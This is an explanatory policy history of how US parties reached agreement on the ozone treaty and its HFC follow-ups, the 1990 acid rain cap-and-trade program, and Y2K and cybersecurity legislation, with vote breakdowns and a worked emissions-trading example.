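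DuPont's scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company expected to charge five to ten times as much for them as for CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were still available. A worldwide limit on CFCs would force them to switch, and few companies had the capital and engineering skill to supply the new chemicals. The makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had only a modest reason to object, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a new machine.

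DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. A treaty would apply to its European rivals too, and would probably move more slowly than the EPA, which wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years. DuPont preferred twenty or thirty. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) similarly argues that the United States used the treaty to extend to other countries a level of protection it already enforced at home.

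DuPont said that its policy had evolved with the best available evidence (Glas, *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). The timing partly supports this. In mid-1986 two DuPont scientists modeled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

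They may not have needed to, since DuPont had been moving toward substitutes for two years. The same month, before the panel's report came out, DuPont's chairman had written that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the letter as proof of bad faith. The letter could equally show that the company changed its mind when the data changed. In *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the Los Angeles Times quoted the NRDC's lawyer, who called the decision to stop production "a late conversion" but welcomed it.

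Some histories present DuPont as the leader, and others say that regulation forced it to act. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees some truth in the idea that regulation drove the new technology, but argues that this idea understates the power that companies had from controlling the technology. Negotiators could ask for deep cuts more easily after the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years.

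Two comparisons suggest that the threat of regulation came before industry's support for it. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat receded, and moved back toward them when it returned. European producers also stood to profit from substitutes in the long run, but they resisted significant cuts until late in the negotiations. They had not been through an aerosol ban and faced less pressure at home. DuPont was willing to accept controls by 1987, before the Senate voted, mainly because government rules from a decade earlier and the prospect of stricter ones had made CFCs a worse business.

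### The treaty and the Senate vote

The final treaty closely matched Reagan's instructions. It froze CFC consumption in industrial countries at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten more years to comply. The members also agreed to review the science regularly and to adjust the limits. They tightened the limits in 1990 and again in 1992, when industrial countries agreed to end CFC production by January 1996. By 1991 DuPont had invested in substitutes, and that year it encouraged the EPA to speed up the American timetable.

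The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on March 14, 1988. Reagan said the vote showed the country's willingness to act "promptly and decisively" (quoted in Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Republicans had disagreed earlier, inside the administration. The White House deliberately did not publicize Reagan's decision to overrule his cabinet, and Republican senators voted on a treaty that a popular conservative president was asking them to approve. Many Democrats had wanted stronger limits for years, so they could hardly deny him the credit.

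A lack of public attention does not explain the vote, because the ozone hole was famous and Hodel's sunglasses had made the dispute a national joke. The parties still did not split, which suggests that publicity alone is not enough to divide them.

### How durable was the agreement?

Republicans won control of the House in 1994, and some soon tried to undo the phase-out. Tom DeLay of Texas, the third-ranking House Republican, introduced *H.R. 475* (1995), a one-sentence bill to repeal the ozone title that Congress had added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. John Doolittle of California introduced another bill to postpone the end of CFC production from January 1996 to January 2000, according to Down To Earth.

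A House science subcommittee discussed both bills that September, as AIP reported in *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). Its Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, questioned the evidence for the earlier deadline, and a witness told members that there was no scientific consensus on ozone depletion. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, defended the decision to act on the best science available at the time. So did Kevin Fay, who represented 250 companies that made or used the chemicals. He said that in 1980 the companies had expected research to disprove the theory. They changed their minds after taking part in a 1986 scientific assessment.

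Some state Republicans joined the revolt. Arizona's governor, Fife Symington, backed a measure to allow CFC production in the state, and a Texas legislator copied it. The legislator's aide said in the Phoenix New Times article *Freon Easy* that the Texas bill would not have much effect and that the message mattered more.

Neither federal bill became law, and American production of CFCs for most uses ended on schedule. Repeal would have helped few large companies, because they had already paid for the switch. Still, only seven years after Republicans voted unanimously for the treaty, a leading House Republican proposed repealing the law that carried it out. The chemicals and the treaty had not changed, and the scientific case had grown stronger, but the new House majority was campaigning against federal regulation in general, and the ozone rules were a convenient example.

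Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80 percent or more over the following decades. The agreement was the next test of the treaty's bipartisan support because it used the treaty against climate change, an issue that already divided Republicans and Democrats.

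Congress acted at home first, with the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which required the EPA to cut the production and import of HFCs 85 percent by 2036. Its main sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where companies make substitutes for HFCs, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware. Manufacturers supported the bill because they had invested in replacements and wanted one national schedule. To win over John Barrasso, the Republican chairman of the Senate environment committee, the sponsors agreed to limit, for at least five years, how states could regulate certain essential uses. Congress then added the bill to a package of government spending and pandemic relief, which President Trump signed. Neither chamber took a separate final vote on HFCs, so the list of sponsors and the concession to Barrasso are better evidence of Republican support than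 the vote on the package.

The Senate voted separately on the Kigali Amendment, approving it 69 to 27 on September 21, 2022, a little more than the two-thirds that treaties require. All 48 Democrats and allied independents who voted were in favor, along with 21 of 48 Republicans (44 percent), a party gap of 56 points. Because most Republicans who voted opposed the amendment, the vote does not meet the definition of bipartisan used here, though news reports often called it that.

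Several conditions had hardly changed between 1988 and 2022. The industry was in favor, the remedy was a gradual switch to new chemicals, and domestic law already required most of the cuts. But in 2022 the harm was to the climate, an issue voters associated with Democrats, and a Democratic president was asking for the vote. Either difference could have reduced Republican support, as could the general growth in party conflict over those 34 years. The 1995 bills targeted the original ozone rules, which suggests that climate change was not the whole reason for the loss of support.

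The AIM Act has lasted into Trump's second term, though the EPA has moved to loosen the rules that implement it. In October 2025 the agency proposed relaxing limits on HFCs in some new equipment, including supermarket refrigerators, and giving companies more time to comply, which it said would lower costs. The trade association for makers of cooling equipment objected that this would keep demand for the old refrigerants high while the law reduced their supply. The EPA cannot change the overall schedule by regulation, because Congress set it in the statute. The law caps HFC supply at 60 percent of the baseline from 2024 through 2028 and at 15 percent from 2036.

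## How did Congress agree on acid rain after a decade of deadlock?

In 1990 Congress ordered power plants to cut acid rain pollution by about half. It had failed to pass such a law throughout the 1980s, with opponents in both parties. The ozone treaty had required little of most voters, but acid rain controls threatened to raise electricity bills and close coal mines, mainly in a few states.

### From smokestacks to lakes

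When a power plant burns coal, the sulfur in it becomes sulfur dioxide. The gas reacts in the air to form sulfuric acid, which falls in rain, snow or dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles downwind. Nitrogen oxides from the same plants form nitric acid.

*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) points out that earlier clean-air rules had made acid rain worse. The rules of the 1970s limited pollution in the air near each power plant, so utilities built more than 400 tall smokestacks, which cleaned the local air by sending sulfur dioxide to other states.

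Acidic water kills fish. An article in EPA Journal (1991) reported that up to 15 percent of the larger lakes in New York's Adirondack Mountains were chronically acidic, mainly because of acid rain. It also reported that about half of Canada's acid rain came from the United States.

### A dispute between regions

In the mid-1980s, power plants emitted 1,030 pounds of sulfur dioxide a year per resident in West Virginia, 426 in Ohio, and less than one in Vermont. These figures come from Joskow and Schmalensee's 1998 study of the bargaining over the acid rain law, *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*.

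A utility had two main ways to cut its sulfur dioxide emissions. It could install a scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust, for perhaps $75 million at a medium-sized plant, or it could switch to lower-sulfur coal. Coal from the lower Midwest and northern Appalachia was 2 to 3 percent sulfur, while western coal was about 0.5 percent. Switching was often cheaper, but it would put miners out of work in states such as Illinois and West Virginia.

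Western states had their own grievance, because a 1977 law had in effect required every new coal plant to install a scrubber, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. The law protected eastern miners at the expense of fast-growing western states, which were building many of the new plants.

Northeastern and western members of Congress proposed cutting emissions by 6 to 12 million tons a year. Some bills would have spread the cost through a national tax on electricity, which the Northeast and the West opposed. The states that mined high-sulfur coal generally opposed any new controls.

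Two Democrats were responsible for much of the deadlock. Robert Byrd of West Virginia led his party in the Senate throughout the decade. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1981, was mainly concerned with cars rather than coal. He blocked every clean air bill because he expected any such bill to tighten exhaust standards. President Reagan supported the ozone treaty but opposed acid rain controls.

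George Mitchell, a Democrat from Maine, introduced his first acid rain bill in 1981. The Senate never voted on it, or on a stronger bill that came out of committee in 1984. In 1987 he tried again and spent two months negotiating a compromise with the president of the miners' union. Mitchell later wrote in EPA Journal that "few senators would support it," and in October 1988 he gave up until the next Congress.

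### What changed in 1988 and 1989

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president, promised during the 1988 campaign to strengthen the clean air laws and to be "the Environmental President." After he won, Senate Democrats chose Mitchell, the main advocate of acid rain controls, to succeed Byrd, a leading opponent, as majority leader.

Public support for environmental improvements had also grown. Joskow and Schmalensee cite polls in which the share of Americans who wanted them "regardless of cost" rose from 45 percent in 1981 to 80 percent in 1989. The number of eastern coal miners fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990, leaving fewer jobs to protect.

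Bush had said he would look to the marketplace for solutions, and a proposal was ready. In December 1988, Senators Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, and John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, released Project 88, a report directed by the economist Robert Stavins. It urged the next president to use market incentives against pollution, including permits that companies could trade. The Environmental Defense Fund supported the idea and had spent the year circulating its own trading plan for acid rain.

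That plan strongly influenced the officials who drafted Bush's bill. They also hoped the group's support would protect the bill from other environmentalists, some of whom objected to selling a right to pollute. Bush announced his proposal in June 1989, and Dingell himself introduced it in the House the following month.

### How cap and trade works

Older pollution rules usually limited each plant's emissions or specified what equipment it had to install. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues permits, called allowances, that add up to that limit. Each allowance lets its owner emit one ton. A plant that emits less than its allowances permit can sell the extras, and a plant that emits more must buy some.

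Suppose two plants each emit 20,000 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 40,000 to 30,000. It gives each plant 15,000 allowances. Plant A can cut up to 10,000 tons at $200 a ton by switching to cleaner coal. Plant B would need new equipment, which would cost $800 for each ton cut. Plant B agrees to buy 5,000 allowances from Plant A at $500 each.

| | No trade: each plant cuts 5,000 tons | Trade: Plant A cuts 10,000 tons |
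|---|---|---|
| Plant A's cleanup cost | $1 million | $2 million |
| Plant B's cleanup cost | $4 million | $0 |
| Plant B's payment to Plant A | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Plant A's net cost | $1 million | $0.5 million profit |
| Plant B's net cost | $4 million | $2.5 million |
| Total cleanup cost | $5 million | $2 million |
| Total emissions | 30,000 tons | 30,000 tons |

The trade saves $3 million, which the plants happen to split equally at this price, and the air is just as clean.

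If Plant B's senator gets 3,000 of Plant A's allowances moved to Plant B, Plant A still makes all the cuts because it can do so more cheaply. Plant B now needs to buy only 2,000 allowances, which saves it $1.5 million at Plant A's expense. Total emissions and total cleanup costs stay the same. Legislators could therefore use allowances to compensate one another's states without weakening the cap, as long as the plants could trade easily.

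### Allowances as bargaining chips

The law aimed to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons a year from their 1980 level. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered 261 of the dirtiest generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. Phase II began in 2000 and extended the program to nearly every power plant that burned fossil fuels. It set a permanent cap of 8.95 million tons a year, which applied after some temporary extra allowances ran out. A utility that exceeded its allowances had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton and make up the excess the following year.

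The government gave away nearly all the allowances, which negotiators expected to be worth about $5 billion a year. Utilities would have fought an auction, and free allowances gave Congress something to bargain with.

When the Senate began debate in January 1990, Majority Leader George Mitchell did not have the 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Bush was threatening to veto the committee's bill because of its cost. Mitchell suspended the debate and spent a month negotiating with the administration in a room next to his office.

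To help high-sulfur coal states, the negotiators started Phase I a year earlier than Bush had proposed. They used the 3.5 million tons of emissions this saved as bonus allowances, mainly for utilities that installed scrubbers instead of switching to lower-sulfur coal. Western senators then complained that their cleaner utilities were getting nothing for past efforts, so Mitchell helped write a bonus for those utilities too. Quentin Burdick of North Dakota, who chaired the environment committee, secured extra allowances for plants in his state that burned lignite, a low-grade coal.

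Such favors could together have made the law much weaker. To prevent this, the negotiators included a "ratchet" that scaled down almost everyone's Phase II allowances to fit a fixed total. Most of them expected it to cut allowances by less than 5 percent, but the EPA calculated the cut in 1992 as 9.6 percent.

It is hard to tell how many votes the allowances won. Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received the largest special allocation in Phase I, 200,000 allowances a year, but House and Senate negotiators added it only after both chambers had passed their bills by wide margins, and the final votes were almost the same. The bonuses from Mitchell's talks probably mattered more, because he still lacked the votes then. Even so, Joskow and Schmalensee found that the high-sulfur coal states as a group received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible simpler formulas.

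### The votes in 1990

The Senate first passed the bill on April 3, 1990, by 89 to 11, and the House passed its version on May 23 by 401 to 21.

| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 50 of 55 (91%) | 39 of 45 (87%) | 4 points |
| House | 96% | 87% | 9 points |

The Senate figures come from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* and the House percentages from Schmalensee and Stavins. All five Democratic senators who voted no came from West Virginia, Illinois or Ohio.

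The parties were further apart on the environment in general, so something about this bill had brought Republicans over. In the League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Scorecard 1990* (1990), which rated members of Congress on their environmental votes, Senate Democrats averaged 65 percent and Senate Republicans 32 percent.

Congress agreed partly because the leaders kept a divisive proposal out of the bill. Byrd proposed generous aid for miners who lost their jobs because of the law. Senate Democrats supported him 38 to 16, against their own leader, but most Republicans were opposed and the amendment lost by one vote. Bush had threatened to veto any bill that included it. If it had passed, the final vote might have been much more partisan. Congress later added a smaller program for displaced workers in all industries.

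Scientific findings had little to do with the agreement. Congress had set up a ten-year acid rain research program that cost about $600 million, but Joskow and Schmalensee saw no visible effect on the 1990 debates. Some of the program's findings even helped opponents, because they showed that the number of acidic lakes had grown only slightly in ten years. The economic case was also much weaker than the one for the ozone treaty. Some studies at the time estimated that the law's benefits would roughly equal its costs.

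### Emissions fell faster and more cheaply than expected

Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants cut their sulfur dioxide emissions from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004 while generating 25 percent more electricity from coal. Nearly every plant complied, and emissions fell to the level of the permanent cap in 2007 and to 5.1 million tons by 2010, although by then utilities also faced a stricter 2005 rule.

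In 1991 a writer in EPA Journal expected companies to spend $4 billion or more a year on the acid rain rules. Later estimates put the cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Studies comparing the program with various conventional rules found savings of 15 to 90 percent.

Schmalensee and Stavins were not neutral, since Schmalensee had helped prepare Bush's proposal and negotiate it with the Senate, and Stavins had directed Project 88. But they explain why trading deserves only part of the credit. Congress had deregulated railroads in 1976 and 1980, and by 1993 the average cost of shipping low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants had fallen by more than half. Many plants would have switched to this coal even without an acid rain law. About a third of the early reduction in emissions came from railroad deregulation, and cheap western coal would have made a conventional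 program less expensive too. But a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere would have given utilities little reason to switch.

The benefits were far larger than expected, at $59 billion to $116 billion a year. More than 95 percent of them came from people breathing fewer fine particles, while lakes and forests recovered slowly. Mitchell recalled a 1987 hearing at which doctors recommended controls on health grounds alone, so Schmalensee and Stavins go too far in calling the health benefits "completely unanticipated."

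### The same tool in 2009

In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have used cap and trade to reduce emissions of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases across most of the economy. The vote was 219 to 212, and 83 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans supported the bill. The Senate abandoned its own version in July 2010.

Republican opponents called the bill "cap-and-tax." President Barack Obama had made the label easier to use by proposing to auction all the allowances, although the House bill initially gave most of them away. Some Democrats from coal states also attacked the bill.

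Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives turned against cap and trade, which Republican administrations had championed. They attribute the change mostly to the general growth of polarization, and particularly to primary elections, in which the most committed voters have the most influence. John McCain, the Republican nominee for president in 2008, supported cap and trade for carbon dioxide in 2007 but moved to the right in 2010, when he faced a primary challenge.

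The bill was also very different from the acid rain law. Sulfur dioxide came mostly from about a thousand power plants, which could install scrubbers or buy cleaner coal. Carbon dioxide comes from burning any fossil fuel, so a cap would affect nearly everyone who drove a car or heated a home, and power plants had no affordable equivalent of a scrubber. The issue was climate change and the president was a Democrat, as in the 2022 vote on the Kigali Amendment.

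### The market design or the president?

The proposal to trade allowances arrived together with the Republican president who sponsored it, so the timing cannot show which one won over Republicans. When Bush signed the law, William Reilly, his appointee as head of the EPA, said in an agency statement (EPA, 1990) that its market-based features had helped break the deadlock. Mitchell gave more weight to Bush's decision to propose a bill, which he said "completely changed the political landscape." Mitchell's account is more persuasive on this point because he was crediting a president of the other party.

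The rest of the 1990 law also suggests that sponsorship mattered more. Congress passed the acid rain program in a bill of nearly 800 pages that also tightened car exhaust standards and regulated 189 toxic chemicals. The toxics rules alone were expected to cost $7 billion a year. Some of these other parts included tradable credits, but many were conventional regulation, and 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber still voted for the bill.

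A Republican president's support was not always enough to pass a law. In 2002 President George W. Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have used cap and trade to cut sulfur dioxide much further. The bill died in a Senate committee in March 2005, even though Republicans controlled the chamber. Many Democrats thought it would weaken other parts of the Clean Air Act. In 1990, most Democrats had wanted an acid rain law for years and needed a Republican president to bring in the votes they lacked.

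Emissions trading may have mattered most before the bill reached Congress. Bush had promised both cleaner air and market solutions, and his officials expected trading to save about $1 billion a year. It would have been harder for him to propose an equally large cut in emissions through conventional rules.

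## Why did both parties act on Y2K and cybersecurity?

In the late 1990s, governments and companies had to repair millions of computer programs before January 1, 2000. The Republican Congress cooperated with President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, on this work in the same months that it impeached him, but the parties fought over who could sue if the repairs failed.

Cybersecurity followed a similar course. Both parties agreed to help companies share warnings about attacks, but only after a bill on security standards had failed.

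### The two-digit year

Computer memory cost about a dollar per byte in the early 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing 1968 as 68. They did not expect their programs to still be in use in 2000, but many were, and newer software had to use the same format to exchange dates with them.

The resulting fault, Y2K, appeared when a program compared dates before and after January 1, 2000. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, uses the example of July 1, 1998, and July 1, 2005, which are seven years apart. A program that kept only the last two digits of each year would calculate 5 − 98 = −93, or 93 years if it ignored the minus sign. With that error, a borrower with a $1,000 loan at 5 percent simple interest would owe $4,650 in interest instead of $350. Some computers rejected credit cards that expired in 2000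 because they read the year as 1900.

No single repair could fix every program. Programmers had to find every date in an estimated 36 million programs written in more than 500 languages. Many chips built into medical devices, pipelines and airport lights also tracked dates, and most were hard to reach or replace.

### Repairs during an impeachment

Members of both parties warned about Y2K. In 1996 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, asked for a study of the problem and urged Clinton to put someone in charge of it. Robert Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah, began questioning bank regulators in early 1997, and that November he too asked Clinton to appoint a Y2K "czar." Three months later Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, and John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, became its chair.

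In April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to set up a special committee, with Bennett as chairman and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, as vice chairman. The committee could not write legislation, but it held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters asking agencies and companies about their progress. In the House, Stephen Horn, a California Republican, published quarterly report cards on each federal agency.

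Koskinen's council set up more than 20 working groups in which federal agencies and trade associations shared what they had learned. *Y2K offers lessons for cybersecurity* (Federal News Network, 2010) describes the government as "a catalyst" rather than a legislator. There was little time to write new regulations, and most companies already had good reason to repair their own computers.

Companies had little reason to admit that they were behind on Y2K. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, corporations suggested privately that they would rather pay a fine for poor disclosure than see their stock price fall. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith. The act also eased the fear that competitors would break antitrust law by sharing information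 about Y2K.

The disclosure act became law on October 19, 1998, eleven days after the House opened its impeachment inquiry. The House impeached Clinton in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999. *Will Your Community Be Ready for the Year 2000?* (1999), from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, records that Koskinen testified to the House about Y2K during the trial. Less than three weeks after the acquittal, the Senate voted 99 to 0 to guarantee loans for small businesses that needed Y2K repairs, according to Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 28* (1999).

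The impeachment probably tested cooperation less than one might expect. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *An oral history of impeachment from veteran staffers*, a former congressional aide recalled that work never really slowed for people outside the House Judiciary Committee.

By December 1999, the White House budget office counted 99.9 percent of critical federal systems as ready for Y2K and said the work had cost the government $8.4 billion since 1996, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business together spent about $100 billion.

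### The lawsuit bill split the parties

Companies also wanted protection from lawsuits over Y2K failures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, led a 200-member coalition supporting a bill to limit such lawsuits. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill, and IndustryWeek's *Senate OKs Y2K Bill; Clinton Faces Dilemma* noted that both were important Democratic constituencies. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued in *House Passes Y2K Microsoft/Intel/IBM Immunity Bill* (1999) that the bill would make it hard or impossible for consumers and small businesses to recover fair compensation.

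| Date in 1999 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | House, first version | 236–190 |
| June 15 | Senate, first version | 62–37 |
| July 1 | House, compromise | 404–24 |
| July 1 | Senate, compromise | 81–18 |

According to ProPublica's *House Vote 128*, 208 of 217 Republicans but only 28 of 208 Democrats voted yes in the first House vote, a gap of more than 80 percentage points. The Senate bill seemed stuck in April with 59 votes, one short of the 60 needed to end debate. Its sponsors then changed it to satisfy two Democrats, Dodd and Ron Wyden of Oregon. It passed in June, but five votes short of the two-thirds needed to override Clinton's promised veto.

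Clinton agreed with the trial lawyers, but he risked losing friends in Silicon Valley. Time's *Y2K Problem?* reported that Republican strategists hoped to win support there. Clinton's aides negotiated a compromise with Congress at the end of June. *Y2K Deal Survives Second Thoughts* (Barr, 1999) reported that some of them complained the next day that Republicans had not fully kept to it, but the White House still backed the bill.

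The final Y2K Act required people to notify a company before suing and gave the company 30 days to respond. Each defendant generally had to pay only for its own share of the damage. The act did not cover personal injuries and applied only to failures before 2003. Clinton signed it on July 20, calling it "extraordinary, time-limited legislation" in his *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act* (1999).

Only 18 senators opposed the final bill, so most of the chamber's 45 Democrats supported it. Seven weeks earlier, nearly nine in ten House Democrats had voted no. Lawmakers changed the bill's terms between the two votes, though the computer fault was the same. Business groups had long wanted to limit lawsuits of all kinds, so the first version looked like part of an older dispute between the parties' supporters. Democrats found a narrow, temporary law easier to accept, though the approaching deadline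 and the technology industry's lobbying probably helped too.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

January 1, 2000, passed quietly. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare paid some claims late and a spy satellite system lost some capability, but technicians fixed most faults quickly. Critics concluded that the government had overreacted. Tom Giammo, a former official at Congress's audit agency, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lessons learned* (2000) that proper risk management would have saved taxpayers a lot of time and money. Koskinen argued in the interview *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the calm showed the repairs had worked.

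The critics' best evidence came from abroad. Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States but had no serious disruptions either. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that it had not expected this. It suggested that other countries were less computerized and that late starters had borrowed American tools and experience. Some had set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Others may have hidden their failures. In the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett said many people abroad were "simply embarrassed" and had kept quiet.

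The fault in business software was real. By March 1998, 37 percent of 128 large American companies had already had Y2K problems, up from 7 percent three months earlier. Fears about chips in machinery were greatly exaggerated. In late 1998 forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but tests a year later pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

The committee judged all the spending necessary, but it had helped lead the campaign it was assessing. More likely, companies and agencies had to repair their business software but could have spent less on chips. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was wasted. Some of it bought new equipment that organizations would soon have needed anyway.

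Politicians can claim little credit for preventing a disaster because voters cannot point to the harm they avoided. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after natural disasters, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. If voters treat technological hazards the same way, the parties have less reason to fight over credit for prevention or to fund it.

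Y2K did not have that second problem because everyone knew the deadline. Koskinen later pointed out that attacks on computers have no such date and that "cybersecurity will be with us forever."

### Why the 2012 bill failed and the 2015 law passed

In 2012 Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent who sat with the Democrats, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The Chamber of Commerce objected that this was new regulation. In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary and offered companies that met them some protection from lawsuits. The Chamber still opposed the bill, partly because it expected the voluntary standards to become mandatory.

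In August the Senate voted 52 to 46 to end debate, eight votes short, with only five Republicans in favor. In October Leon Panetta, the secretary of defense, warned that the country could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor." The Senate tried again in November and got 51 votes.

In February 2013, President Barack Obama used his executive powers to order a federal agency to develop a voluntary security framework with industry. This took the most contested part of the 2012 bill off Congress's agenda and left the less contested idea of information sharing.

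Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are using a website to spread malicious software. If it warns other companies, they can block the site before the criminals reach them. But the bank's lawyers might worry that customers would sue, that cooperating with rival banks would break antitrust law, or that the public could demand to see its warning. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed all three worries and required companies to remove personal information before sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a federal system that automatically sends such warnings to participants' computers.

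| | 2012 bill | 2015 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | Security standards, voluntary in the final version | Voluntary sharing of warnings |
| Liability protection | For companies that met the standards or shared information | For companies that monitored their systems or shared information |
| Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | In favor |
| Main objection | Regulation | Privacy |
| Senate vote | 52–46, short of the 60 needed | 74–21 |

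Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, and Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, sponsored the 2015 bill. In October, 43 of 49 Republicans (88 percent) and 31 of 46 Democrats and allied independents (67 percent) voted for it. Congress added the final version to a spending package that December.

Most of the opposition concerned privacy. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden and other critics feared that companies would hand over their customers' data too, and Apple and other technology companies opposed the bill. More Democrats than Republicans voted no, but both parties had opponents. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the law.

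Several of the seven conditions were already present in 2012. Collins was a sponsor from the more skeptical party, military and intelligence officials supported the bill, and a failed power grid would hurt both parties' voters. The clearest changes by 2015 were the remedy and the position of industry. The two were linked, because the Chamber moved from opposition to support when Congress stopped asking companies to meet standards.

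Other things had changed as well. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and in mid-2015 the government revealed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from its personnel agency. The breach may have won some votes, but Panetta's speech had failed to do so in 2012, which suggests that fear of an attack was not enough.

The parties reached agreement on the 2015 law by leaving out any requirement that companies make their computers safer. Like the Y2K disclosure act, the law protected companies that shared information.

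### A new agency and mandatory reporting

In 2018 Congress turned an office in the Department of Homeland Security into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency leads the protection of civilian federal networks and helps companies that run critical infrastructure. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote, and President Trump signed the law. The 2015 law has the same initials, but here "CISA" means the agency.

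The new agency mostly offered companies advice and help, so creating it placed little burden on them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 went further, requiring companies in critical sectors to tell CISA about serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

Two attacks had shown how little the government knew. In 2020 a private security firm, rather than the government, discovered that Russian spies had used software from the company SolarWinds to enter federal networks. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline after criminals locked some of its computers, and drivers in the Southeast faced shortages. The Senate approved mandatory reporting of cyberattacks by unanimous consent on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress passed the final version in a spending package on March 10.

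This case is evidence against the idea that the parties can agree only on voluntary measures. But a duty to report an attack is much lighter than a duty to prevent one, and the sponsors had made it lighter by dropping an earlier proposal for a 24-hour deadline. They also protected companies from lawsuits over their reports.

Congress left CISA to decide exactly who must report and what the reports must contain. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Mandatory reporting has not taken effect, more than four years after the parties agreed on it.

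### How the national-security frame works

Politicians often frame cyberattacks as a threat from foreign enemies, especially Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. A lawmaker who opposes regulation can then support a cybersecurity measure as national defense. Supporters of limits on AI chip exports similarly appeal to the rivalry with China. The harm from cyberattacks falls on the whole country, and both parties usually trust the military officers and intelligence officials who can explain it.

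The frame also gives sponsors an easier way to pass cybersecurity measures, which is to add them to the annual defense authorization bill. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, and a measure in that bill doesn't need its own debate or 60 Senate votes. The defense bill that became law in August 2018 created the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission, and Congress put about two dozen of its recommendations into the defense bill it passed in December 2020. Trump vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons, including a dispute over social media law, and majorities of both parties overrode him in January 2021.

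The 2012 votes showed that the frame doesn't make every remedy acceptable. It has been least persuasive when the government's response affected Americans' own messages, elections or speech.

Treating surveillance as a security issue did not produce agreement, but the disagreement did not follow party lines. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including some messages to or from Americans. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collection for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. About 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted for it.

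*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the authority expired in 2026, but a court certification allows the program to run until March 2027.

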